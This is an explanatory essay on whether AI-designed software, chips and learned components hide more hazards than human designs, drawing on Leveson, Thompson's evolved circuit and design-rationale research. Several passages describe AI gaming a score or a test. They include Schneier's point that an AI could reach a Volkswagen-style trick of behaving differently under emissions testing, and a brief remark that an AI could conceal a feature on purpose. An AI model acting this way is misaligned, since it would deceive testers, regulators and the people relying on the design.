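# Whether AI-designed systems would contain more hidden hazardous features than human-designed ones

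## What a hidden hazardous feature is, and how AI designs things

A hidden hazardous feature is a part or behaviour of an engineered system that works as built, can cause harm under some condition, and is unknown to the people who test or operate the system. Engineers have always left such features in aircraft, chemical plants and software, and investigators have often found them only after an accident. In the 2020s AI systems began to do a growing share of design work, starting with software. That raises the question of whether AI-designed systems, meaning systems in which an AI made most of the design choices, will contain more or fewer of these features than human-designed ones. One view is that AI will add mechanisms that nobody can explain and nobody wrote down. Another view is that AI will record every design choice and check the rarely used paths through a design that human engineers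 never had time to check.

### What the definition leaves out

A part "works as built" when it does what its design makes it do, whether or not the designer intended that behavior. This distinguishes a hidden hazardous feature from a component failure. A valve that rusts shut no longer does what its design calls for, and engineers guard against that with better valves and spares. Those measures don't help when the control logic opens a valve at a dangerous time, because a better valve or a spare on the same logic would open too.

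Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, has long studied accidents of this sort. Control, a trade magazine on industrial automation, quoted her as saying, "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed." She blamed interactions among components that designers couple ever more tightly, and thought computers and software made the problem worse. The essay *System safety* (2018) quotes her book, which treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". On this view, the designer has to keep the whole system's behaviour within safe limits, which reliable parts alone do not ensure.

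A component failure can trigger a hidden feature. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a hypothetical chemical plant where a trained model judges when the exhaust vents can safely be open. A windstorm disrupts several sensors, the model keeps reporting "safe", and a cloud of chlorine drifts out through the open vents. The sensor faults are component failures that trigger a hidden feature, the model's output of "safe" on bad sensor data. Nobody knew about this feature, though it had been present since the plant switched the model on.

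Operator error is harder to separate, because an operator is often the last person to have touched the controls. *The Reasons for Accidents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports Leveson's observation that when a system has human operators, they are the most likely to be blamed. Her example is the coupling of railway carriages by hand, which disabled about 170,000 workers in seven years of the late nineteenth century and which railroad managers blamed on worker error. That hazard was part of the design, but it wasn't hidden. In the strict sense, an operator errs when he knows what the system will do, or could easily have known, and still acts wrongly. If he acts sensibly on a misleading panel, the panel's design is at fault. ECSS's *Sneak analysis* (1997), a standard for European space projects, uses the term "sneak label" for wrong or imprecise wording on a control or display that can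 lead an operator to give the system the wrong input. The standard lists sneak labels among sneak circuits, which are latent conditions that designers build in by accident and that can trigger an unwanted function, or block a wanted one, even when no part has failed.

An ordinary bug is easier to find than a hidden hazardous feature, though the same kind of mistake can cause either. A program that crashes whenever it starts has a defect that is dangerous in some settings, but the first person to run it will notice. An error in a date calculation is an ordinary bug if it shows up in the first test, but a hidden hazardous feature if it shows up only on 29 February, in an infusion pump at a hospital where no one knows about it.

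### Hidden from whom

A hazardous feature can be hidden from the operators, the testers, the designers, or everyone, and the remedy differs in each case. Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS, the software that could push down the nose of a 737 MAX, but the manuals that airline pilots received did not describe it. Someone needed to tell the pilots. When the designers themselves do not know about a feature, someone has to search for it before manuals or training can cover it.

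Operators may also know about a hazardous feature that testers don't. For example, the operators of a plant may know that a certain pump surges when two valves open together, but never have told the people who test the next version. The feature is then hidden only from the testers, but that is enough for it to pass testing.

Whether a hazardous feature is hidden depends only on what people know. Suppose a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes, runs and submits code with little human direction) notes a dangerous interaction in the two-hundredth file of its documentation, and no tester or operator ever opens the file. The hazard is hidden even though it is in the design record, which is everything written down about the design. Much of the disagreement about AI design concerns cases like this one, where someone could have known about the hazard but did not.

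### Three ways in which AI designs

The most familiar way for an AI to design something is to write code or drawings that a person can read. An engineer describes what she wants, and the AI agent reads the existing files, writes new ones, runs the tests, corrects what fails, and submits the result as a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description for someone to review. The result is the same kind of thing a human programmer produces, and a reader with enough time can follow each line and ask what it is for. Hazards in such a design are hard to find mostly because there is so much to read, or because pieces written at different times interact.

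A second way is to search for a physical layout that meets a target. To design a metal bracket, for example, an engineer specifies the loads it must bear, the space it may fill and a quantity to minimise, such as weight. A program proposes a shape, a simulator computes the stresses, and the program alters the shape and keeps the changes that improve the score. After many thousands of rounds, it stops at a shape that no human designer would have drawn. Anyone can measure that shape precisely, but the only reason for a given strut may be that shapes with it scored better than shapes without it. The bracket can therefore be an opaque design, meaning one that works although no human can explain how. The score also covers only what the simulator models, so if the simulator leaves out vibration, the search could settle on a shape that vibrates until it breaks.

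The third way is to train a learned component, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Engineers choose the network's structure, the examples and a measure of error. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until the error on the examples is small. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The numbers determine the network's behaviour, but a person can learn very little from reading them. Arnold and Toner observed in 2021 that it is often difficult or impossible to understand why such systems act as they do.

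Another of Arnold and Toner's invented cases shows how a hidden hazard can get into a component of this kind. A maker of driverless taxis trains its vision system to brake when it detects a human face close to the windscreen. Engineers test it by stepping in front of speeding cars on a track, and the cars brake. Then several cities put a concert advertisement with a large picture of the singer's face on the sides of their buses, and the taxis begin to stop short whenever they come near one, causing thousands of collisions. Every part did what training had made it do, but the engineers had not tested what else the cars would mistake for a face. The same brief also describes a skin-cancer app that was trained and tested mainly on northern European data, and which misses cancers on darker skin for years before public health researchers notice the deaths.

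In practice, the three ways mix. A coding agent can write the script that runs a layout search, or prepare the data on which someone trains a network, so readable code can produce a component that nobody can read. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* says that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports increasingly using Claude to run experiments and to generate and process training data.

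### How much of the designing AI does in late 2026

Most of the existing figures are about code, and the most striking ones come from AI companies reporting on themselves. Anthropic says Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic put the share at over 90% of contributions for September 2026, according to Business Standard.

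That last number is hard to interpret. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the filing, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and does not disclose how much of the generated code goes into production without human editing. Anthropic also concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

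Google's figure has risen similarly. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google counts only code that its engineers have approved. Figures from outside the large laboratories are much less precise. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025. "Significantly assisted" is a looser standard than Google's. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but it is clearly rising. Anthropic, in a study of how people use its coding agent, reports that such agents are now active in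 over twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share it designs, though, because a programmer or agent who types out someone else's plan has made few of the choices that matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of the gap. It estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the March figure, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists credited mostly people with the ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one said that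 an agent had suggested important ones. So AI has probably designed, in the strict sense, a great many functions and modules by now, but rather few complete systems.

The amount of material has almost certainly increased. According to Anthropic's filing, the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The company's earlier multiple, eight times for the typical engineer in the second quarter, counts merged code, so the two figures do not form a growth curve. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the working hours of interactive AI agents at the company exceeded those of employees by six to one. It identifies human attention as the bottleneck, since even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

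### What "more" could mean

A claim that AI design brings "more" hidden hazards can mean more in total, more per unit of design, or more that remain unknown when people start to use the system. These measures can easily differ. In an interview reported in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, Pichai said that in the four weeks after Google introduced a new coding agent, Argon, engineers submitted 30% more code changes and rollbacks (reversals of changes that turned out badly) fell by a third. If he meant the number of rollbacks, the rate per change fell by about half. If he meant the rate, the number fell by about 13%. Either way, the figure covers only faults that somebody noticed, so it would be the same whether the code contained many unnoticed hazards or none.

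The third meaning is the one that matters to someone about to board the aircraft, and a short formula sets out what it depends on:

H = N × p × (1 − f × c)

A design with N features, a share p of which are hazardous, contains N × p hazards. Somebody or something finds or records a share f of these hazards, and information about a share c of those found reaches the testers and operators, who understand it. The testers and operators therefore know about a share f × c of all the hazards, and the number left hidden is H = N × p × (1 − f × c).

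The disagreements about AI design concern these variables. N depends on whether AI produces larger designs, and p on whether it makes more dangerous choices in them. f depends on whether AI's records match what it built and whether a machine can find the paths that people miss. c depends on whether anyone reads and understands the result.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. A human team produces a design with 1,000 features, of which 2% are hazardous, and its testers and operators know about half of the hazards. An AI produces a design for the same job with 3,000 features, but is twice as careful with each, so 1% are hazardous.

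| Design | N | p | Hazards present (N × p) | f × c | Left hidden (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| AI, better known | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 0.8 | 6 |
| AI, less well known | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 0.6 | 12 |

The AI design has half as many hazards per feature as the human design, but 50% more hazards in total. Whether it also has more hidden hazards depends on f × c. The two designs have the same number of hidden hazards when 30 × (1 − f × c) = 10, which happens when f × c is two thirds. Below that, the AI design has more, even if its users know a larger share of its hazards than the human design's users know of theirs.

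The break-even point moves quickly with the other terms. If the AI is no more careful than the human team and 2% of its 3,000 features are hazardous, the design contains 60 hazards, and f × c must reach five sixths for it to have as few hidden hazards as the human design. Because f and c multiply, a high value of one makes up for a low value of the other only up to a point. If the AI in the table recorded every hazard (f = 1) but testers and operators took in 60% of what it recorded (c = 0.6), the result would still be the bottom row. With c below two thirds, even a complete record would leave that AI's design with more hidden hazards than the human one.

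The formula is a simple tally with several limitations. It gives a jammed cup holder and a jammed rudder the same weight. It counts hazards, not accidents, and known hazards can kill people too. It also uses a single value of c, although c can differ between groups. For MCAS, c was high among Boeing's engineers and close to zero among airline pilots, so H has to be calculated separately for each group. How finely features are divided matters less than it may seem, because splitting every feature in two doubles N and roughly halves p.

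A more serious problem is that p may not stay constant as N grows. Leveson's accidents without failures arise from interactions between components, and the number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of parts. 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs, and 3,000 make about nine times as many. Most pairs never interact, and a good designer keeps it that way by isolating parts from each other. But if a small fixed fraction of pairs is dangerous, tripling the size of a design multiplies those hazards by about nine, and the AI in the example would have to be far more than twice as careful to compensate.

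## The case that AI designers would add more hidden mechanisms

People have mostly built things from parts whose workings they understood. An AI can produce a working design without anyone understanding how its parts work, and the argument that AI-designed systems would contain more hidden hazards starts from this difference. The best versions of the argument concern other dangers of AI, so they need some adapting before they apply to a bracket or a control program.

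The shortest version appears on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set it out in four steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival):

1. Humans have so far developed technology largely by understanding the mechanisms involved.
2. Developers make AI systems by starting from a random system and modifying it repeatedly towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms that result.
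3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences.
4. If such systems are powerful, the consequences may be catastrophic.

This argument is about AI systems themselves, so it applies directly to learned components. It also fits a layout search, which works by repeated modification. It fits code less well, since a person can read what a coding agent wrote. The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Grace and colleagues assert without evidence. They also list two objections. Developing technology without understanding it may not be so rare, since much of drug development is trial and error. And even if the risk is unusually high for a technology, it could still be small.

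The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), gives a reason to believe the third step. He argues that AIs consider more types of solution than people do and lack the unspoken sense of context that makes a human designer reject some of them. One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bump sensors on its back.

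Schneier's most useful example is Volkswagen, whose engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect an emissions test and behave differently during it. Regulators did not notice for years. He argues that an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same trick without any notion of cheating, and that neither regulators nor the manufacturer would realise.

Schneier adds that an AI can find such tricks only where someone has formalised the rules, the goal and the feedback, which is why most of his examples come from simulations. Much of engineering meets that condition, because requirements such as load limits and weight targets are already numbers. His claim that an AI has no idea of the intent behind a rule is less accurate now. A coding agent in 2026 takes instructions in ordinary language and can explain what was wrong with Volkswagen's software, but it may still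 use a similar trick in its own work.

In *Intellectual Debt* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use an answer that works before anyone knows why. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody could explain how it works until 1995. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil still describes its mechanism as unknown. Zittrain thinks this debt is often worth taking on, and that machine learning lets people take on much more of it.

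The danger Zittrain describes is close to a hidden hazardous feature. When nobody knows how something works, it is hard to predict how it will behave in an unusual situation. MIT undergraduates changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. Zittrain expects engineers to build components that nobody understands into larger systems and forget about them, "like the asbestos of yesteryear".

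### Why a search leaves no reasons behind

When a program searches for a bracket design, it keeps an altered version if that version scores higher than the current one. Nothing else about the altered version affects the decision, so an unexplained mechanism can get into the design.

A harmful side effect that the score doesn't measure, such as vibration, therefore cannot count against a change. The program may also keep a change because of an effect nobody intended. For example, reversing reduced the number of bumps the vacuum cleaner registered, as steering around the furniture would have, and the score could not distinguish between the two.

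A human engineer who adds a capacitor to a circuit usually has a reason, such as suppressing electrical noise. She can write it down, and a colleague can later check whether it still holds. The complete log of an automated design search would consist of entries such as "thinned strut 14, score rose from 0.812 to 0.813". This log could be accurate and still contain no reason for the strut's shape, because there was none beyond the score. Stricter documentation rules would not help, so someone would have to work out by experiment what the strut does, as pharmacologists eventually did for aspirin.

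### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran the classic experiment of this kind in the 1990s (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). He used a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells did and which neighbours it took input from.

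The circuit had to tell apart two square waves, one of 1 kHz and one of 10 kHz, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this trivial, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip, and many people thought the task could not be done. Each cell passed on a signal within about five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second.

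Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and added up the output voltage during each tone. The score was in essence:

score ∝ | k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz tones) |

A circuit scored well if its output differed strongly between the tones, in either direction. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places by combining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. It ran 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, in two to three weeks.

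The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected an early problem. With both set to 1, quirks in how the equipment summed the voltages gave a small positive score to useless circuits that merely connected the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson noticed the problem because he knew what a useless circuit looked like, and he adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero.

The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts for both tones. By generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, though the waveforms looked very strange. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem absurd to a digital designer. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect on the oscilloscope, and the last rare spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The search had used the chip's logic gates as amplifiers with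 continuously varying voltages instead of for logic. The chip's makers never intended them to be used this way.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output and found that about half the cells had no such path. He also had a program pick cells at random, hold each at a constant value, and leave it that way if the score did not drop. Only 32 cells had to stay active, and some of them had no path to the output. Holding any one of these cells constant still severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. A program that listed every path in the circuit diagram would have missed their influence, because it did not travel along any connection in the diagram.

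The second check also had a weakness. Fixing any one of certain cells in the top-left corner caused a drop in score too small for the program to detect, but fixing them all had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to see the occasional spike.

The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search, the chip had stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated it to 43°C and cooled it to 23.5°C, the output briefly flickered to the wrong voltage on one of the two tones at both temperatures. This was to be expected because the circuit had no clock and so depended on electrical properties that change with temperature.

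A circuit so dependent on fine physical detail seemed likely to fail on a second chip of the same model. Thompson ran a milder test by moving the final population to a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

This is the strongest physical evidence that a search can use effects that nobody specified and that do not appear on the diagram. It is also an extreme case, because Thompson had deliberately removed the constraints that engineers normally impose. He explains that human designers give up some performance to break a system into parts they can understand separately, and to restrict how those parts interact. A search scored only on performance is not rewarded for doing this. Clive Davidson's magazine report *Creatures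 from primordial silicone* covers a related Thompson circuit that told the spoken word "go" from "stop". It says that Thompson did not know how the circuit worked and had no designer to ask.

### The Princeton wireless chips

Nobody put Thompson's circuit into a product, but engineers have since used similar methods to design the kinds of parts found in phones. Researchers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published one for wireless chips in *Nature Communications* on 30 December 2024, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. Their method is a form of inverse design, in which an engineer specifies what a structure should do to a signal and an algorithm finds a shape that does this.

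*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the procedure. The researchers represented a patch of chip as a grid of squares, from 10 by 10 up to 25 by 25, with each square in one of two states. The largest grid has 2⁶²⁵, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸, possible patterns. They trained neural networks to predict how a pattern would scatter and radiate radio waves, which is much quicker than a full physical simulation. A program then generated 4,000 random patterns, selected those whose predicted behaviour was closest to the target, altered them at random to make 4,000 more, and repeated the process. This took about six minutes for a patch 0.3 mm across, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

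The group used the method to design antennas, filters, resonators and signal splitters. They had some of the designs manufactured, and the measured performance was similar to the predictions. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," according to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. He explained that a conventional designer puts a chip together piece by piece so that the signal flows as intended. According to Live Science, many of the generated designs did not work at all, and Sengupta said that human designers were still needed to correct some pitfalls.

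The group has since automated more of the process. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) presents a system that also chooses how the circuit is arranged around the shapes, and turns a specification into a layout ready for manufacture. Its designs are "often non-traditional and non-intuitive", and the group built and measured some of them. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, reports that Sengupta compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code in his own account in *IEEE Spectrum*.

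These shapes can be hard to explain even when no neural network is involved. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) reports that Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California design radio chips without one. Their program starts from a simple shape such as a spiral, adds or removes a speck of metal at random, runs a full simulation, and undoes the change if performance has not improved. It works across as many as seven layers of metal, and a commercial foundry has manufactured the chips. Chenna says, "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work", and Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly 30 years, cannot explain it either. The search is the whole design process, so the opacity must come from it.

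Other groups now build similar hardware. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, made an amplifier in which a single pixelated structure does four jobs, including combining power and matching impedance. It converted 51–63% of its supply power into signal at peak output, but an engineer can't point to a separate part that does each job. The University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026) instead describes a search that evolves a graph of the circuit, which a program then converts into a layout. This probably gives engineers more information about how the circuit works, since they can at least see which elements connect to which.

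### More designs, and more parts that learned their behaviour

None of this applies to ordinary code, which a person can read. There, the case depends mainly on volume. In the formula H = N × p × (1 − f × c), more features (N) mean more hidden hazards (H) unless a smaller share of features is hazardous or testers and operators learn about a larger share of the hazards. Whether AI makes more or fewer dangerous choices per feature has to be measured, but the volume argument holds even if AI and humans make them at the same rate. If AI triples the number of features and testing hours stay the same, testers have a third as much time for each feature.

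The same pressure is reaching hardware. Cutting the time from 21 days to six minutes is a speed-up of about 5,000 times, so a team that used to examine one design can now have thousands to examine. Nvidia applies AI at five stages of chip design, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. *AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster* (Zewe, 2026) describes a way to train a small model to design analog circuits at least as well as the largest language models do. However, one of Nvidia's five stages is verifying finished designs, so AI may also give teams more time for checking.

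Volume matters most where designs interact. Zittrain describes two booksellers on Amazon in 2011 who each set prices by a simple automatic rule. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each round of adjustments multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a book that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds, which is roughly what the cheaper copy cost when a biologist noticed it. The hazard came from the interaction between the rules, although both were easy to read. Zittrain compares this with drugs, and says the number of tests for bad interactions must grow exponentially with the number of drugs. That holds if any combination might cause trouble, not just pairs. Twenty drugs form only 190 pairs but about a million possible combinations.

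Learned components add to the problem because training is also a search scored on results, and it keeps whatever reduces the network's error. Arnold and Toner's imaginary taxi, which braked for a singer's face on the side of a bus, had a learned vision system. If AI makes such components easier to train, engineers will probably use them where they would once have written a rule. Zittrain notes that these components can end up inside larger models, where people forget about them while the training data goes out of date.

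Engineers may also learn less from accidents. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI's Hidden Unpayable Intellectual Debt* cites the CrowdStrike outage, in which faulty software disabled 8.5 million devices. Engineers understood the software and quickly found the mistake. The essay argues that engineers can't learn from a failure inside a neural network in this way, because "You can't debug a neural network." That is too strong, since developers can add the failed case to the training examples and test whether the behaviour changes. But they may not know which other cases share the same cause, so similar hazards can remain after the repair.

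An AI could also conceal a feature deliberately, but the argument does not depend on that, because a search with no intentions can produce features that nobody knows about.

### An opaque design can be safe

The weak point in this argument is the inference that a design is hazardous because nobody can explain it. A hidden hazard is a harmful effect that people don't know about, and they can know a design's effects thoroughly without knowing why it works. Doctors, for example, prescribe modafinil by relying on trials of its effects, without knowing why it works.

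The Princeton shapes are opaque designs whose behaviour is easy to establish. An antenna or a filter is a fixed piece of metal with no memory and no software. Its scattering parameters describe how much of a wave entering at one connection comes out at each connection, for each frequency. A filter with two connections has four such numbers per frequency. An engineer who measures them across a wide range of frequencies knows almost everything the filter can do to a signal in that range, whether or not she understands its shape. The neural network that predicted the behaviour is not part of the product, so its errors show up as a difference between prediction and measurement. The many designs that did not work were not hidden hazards either, because simulating or measuring them was enough to reveal the failure.

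Thompson's circuit is a harder case because it is full of feedback loops, and no one can predict its behaviour from its diagram or by any practical calculation. Thompson still discovered its sensitivity to temperature, using a light bulb and an open window, but a tester who hadn't thought to vary the temperature would have passed the circuit.

Engineers can also make the search itself look for robust designs. Instead of scoring a design x under one set of conditions, the program scores it under every condition e in a set E, such as a range of temperatures, and uses the worst result:

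robust score = the lowest s(x, e) for any e in E

If candidates are tested at several temperatures, a circuit that fails when warm will lose to one that keeps working. Thompson planned a similar test, running each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with a range of voltages. He thought success was likely but not certain, because he could not test every combination of conditions. Ten chips, ten temperatures and ten voltages make 1,000 combinations, which would take about 83 minutes per candidate at five seconds each.

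Some of the newer searches already include practical limits. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* describes three components that steer light on a chip, for which researchers limited how sharply the tiny structures could curve so that a factory could make them. The resulting mirrors reflected up to 98.5% of the light. One of the researchers said the shapes were still often ones that "no human would have drawn". Such limits make a part easier to manufacture but don't cover operating conditions that the engineers left out of the score.

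### When opacity becomes a hazard

Suppose a car's radar contains a filter whose shape was found by search, and the engineers scored it only at room temperature and at the radar's own frequencies. At −30°C the filter lets through a signal from a nearby transmitter, the software mistakes the signal for an obstacle, and the car brakes hard on a motorway. The leak is a hidden hazardous feature, but the manufacturer would have found it by measuring the filter from −40°C to 85°C over a wide range of frequencies. It could then have changed the filter or the software, even though nobody could explain the filter's shape.

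An opaque part becomes a hazard only if it behaves differently under conditions that nobody scored or tested, and only if it is connected to something that can do damage, with no independent safeguard in between. Checking the missing conditions must also be impractical, or not occur to anyone. The argument is much stronger for learned components than for metal shapes, because engineers can sweep through the few conditions relevant to a passive filter, but no test can cover every street scene that a vision system has to handle.

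An explanation of how a system works lets people predict its behavior in cases nobody has tested. An engineer who knows that a circuit keeps time with a quartz crystal can predict that a warm afternoon will hardly affect it. With Thompson's circuit, she would have to test the effect of heat. Zittrain adds that people with a theory can notice when it stops fitting, a warning they wouldn't get from correct answers alone.

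How much protection an AI design removes therefore depends on how well engineers understood the human design it replaces. Wireless chips are often too complex for a human to understand fully, as Live Science notes, so engineers already refine them by trial and error. An AI-designed chip with unexplained shapes removes little protection in that case. An AI design would remove much more if it replaced a braking controller that engineers had built from separate parts so that they could analyse each one.

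## The case that AI designers would leave less hidden

Engineers understand many human designs poorly too, because the people who made the choices rarely wrote down their reasons. The case for AI designers is that an AI can leave a fuller account of its choices, so testers and operators learn about more of the hazards, even if the AI chooses no better than an engineer. In the formula H = N × p × (1 − f × c), this argument is mostly about f, the share of hazards that somebody finds or records.

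### How little engineers write down

*A Rational Design Process* (1986), by Parnas and Clements, is a classic description of how human programmers document their designs. The two software researchers, who were connected with the US Naval Research Laboratory, observed that programmers make a long sequence of design decisions and added, "Their rationale is rarely explained." In their view, most programmers regard documentation as "a necessary evil" and write it afterwards because some bureaucrat requires it. Programmers don't expect it to be useful, so they take little care over it, and it turns out not to be useful.

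Even a conscientious author may leave out what a newcomer needs. People who write up a project near its end have worked on it so long that they take its major decisions for granted and instead record the small details they are afraid of forgetting. Parnas and Clements also noted that most requirements documents omit what the system should do when a problem keeps it from doing its whole job. The programmer then has to decide, and may be the only person who ever knows what the decision was.

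Two decades later, Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008), in *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*, analysed replies from 81 software designers and architects with an average of 17 years in the industry. Respondents rated nine kinds of information on a five-point scale, both for importance and for how often they documented it. These are the shares who answered 4 or 5 for some of them:

| Information about the design | Important | Often documented |
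|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 87.6% | 82.7% |
| Assumptions | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Certainty that it would work | 85.2% | 46.9% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64.2% | 49.4% |
| Weaknesses | 61.7% | 35.8% |

Tang and colleagues surveyed designers about nine kinds of design rationale. Respondents documented weaknesses least often, although a note about a weakness is the most likely place to find a hazard. Tang and colleagues suspect that designers prefer to present good news. About 36% of respondents rarely or never recorded the alternatives they had discarded.

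In the same survey, 62.9% of respondents said they documented their reasons completely. But only 35.8% said they often documented weaknesses, so at least 27% of all respondents must have considered their reasons fully documented without often recording the design's weaknesses. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, mostly in Australasia and Asia, and they acknowledge that people who care about documentation may have been more likely to reply.

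Among respondents, 60.5% blamed a lack of time or budget for the failure to document reasons, while fewer than 5% were unaware of the need to do so. *Design Rationale*, a page from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), says designers have little incentive to write down how a thing works, because they already know and the benefit goes to whoever comes later. Horner and Atwood, in *Effective Design Rationale*, add that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words. A designer who runs into trouble also concentrates on fixing the problem rather than recording her thoughts about it. And she may not want to leave a record that critics with more information could later hold against her.

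People also leave organisations while the systems they worked on are still in use. Tang's respondents had stayed with one organisation for 7.65 years on average, whereas a chemical plant or an airliner can remain in service for decades.

### Why earlier attempts to record reasons failed

Researchers call the reasons behind a design its "design rationale", and they have been inventing ways to record it since 1970, when Kunz and Rittel published the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS). Designers using IBIS file each question under a topic, with the positions people take on it and the arguments for each position. Many other notations and tools followed. Forty years after IBIS, Branham, Harrison and McCrickard concluded in *Making Design Rationale Matter* that such systems had "seldom broken through to industry".

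Why human designers fail to record their reasons matters, because AI would remove only some of the possible causes. One possible cause is the work involved. *Rationale Management in Software Engineering* points out that capturing reasons is disruptive and adds overhead, and that the many connections between reasons make a record hard to keep up to date. If that work was the obstacle, an AI that writes quickly and never gets bored would remove most of it.

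Branham and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that researchers kept building new tools but seldom tried them on working designers, so nobody established that the recorded reasons were useful. *Design rationale* (2008), an article on the state of the research, similarly reports that many projects, if not most, received little or no empirical evaluation. An AI that records reasons with almost no effort doesn't solve this problem, because it could fill a project with explanations that nobody wants.

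### Faking a rational design

Parnas and Clements thought that nobody would ever design software by deriving each choice from the requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want, facts discovered midway invalidate earlier choices, and designers are fond of their own old ideas. "Human errors can only be avoided if one can avoid the use of humans," they wrote. They made a more practical proposal, that designers work as best they can but write the documents a rational process would have produced. They called this "faking" the process, and compared it to the way mathematicians publish a tidy proof instead of the muddle that led to it.

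The method is demanding. The designers put each fact in exactly one place in the documents, so that a reader can find it. They record every alternative they considered, and why they considered and rejected it. When a change invalidates a design document, they rewrite that document and all later ones as if the change had been part of the original design.

The main evidence that this helps is a 1978 requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft. It was still in use years after the software entered service. The organisation that tested the software used the document extensively to choose its tests, and engineers used it to describe what a proposed change could and could not alter. This is a single case, from the laboratory that was promoting the method. Parnas and Clements also admit that even faking a rational process is "quite difficult".

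### What changes when a machine does the designing

Much of what Parnas and Clements asked for is clerical work that takes people a long time and a coding agent very little. The software that runs an agent can log in real time every file the agent opens, every command it runs and every plan it writes, so nobody has to interrupt the work or remember it afterwards. The raw log is a poor document because it has the fault Parnas and Clements called "stream of consciousness", in which each fact appears wherever the writer happened to think of it. But an agent can write an organised record from the log, and a sceptical engineer can use the log as evidence to check that record.

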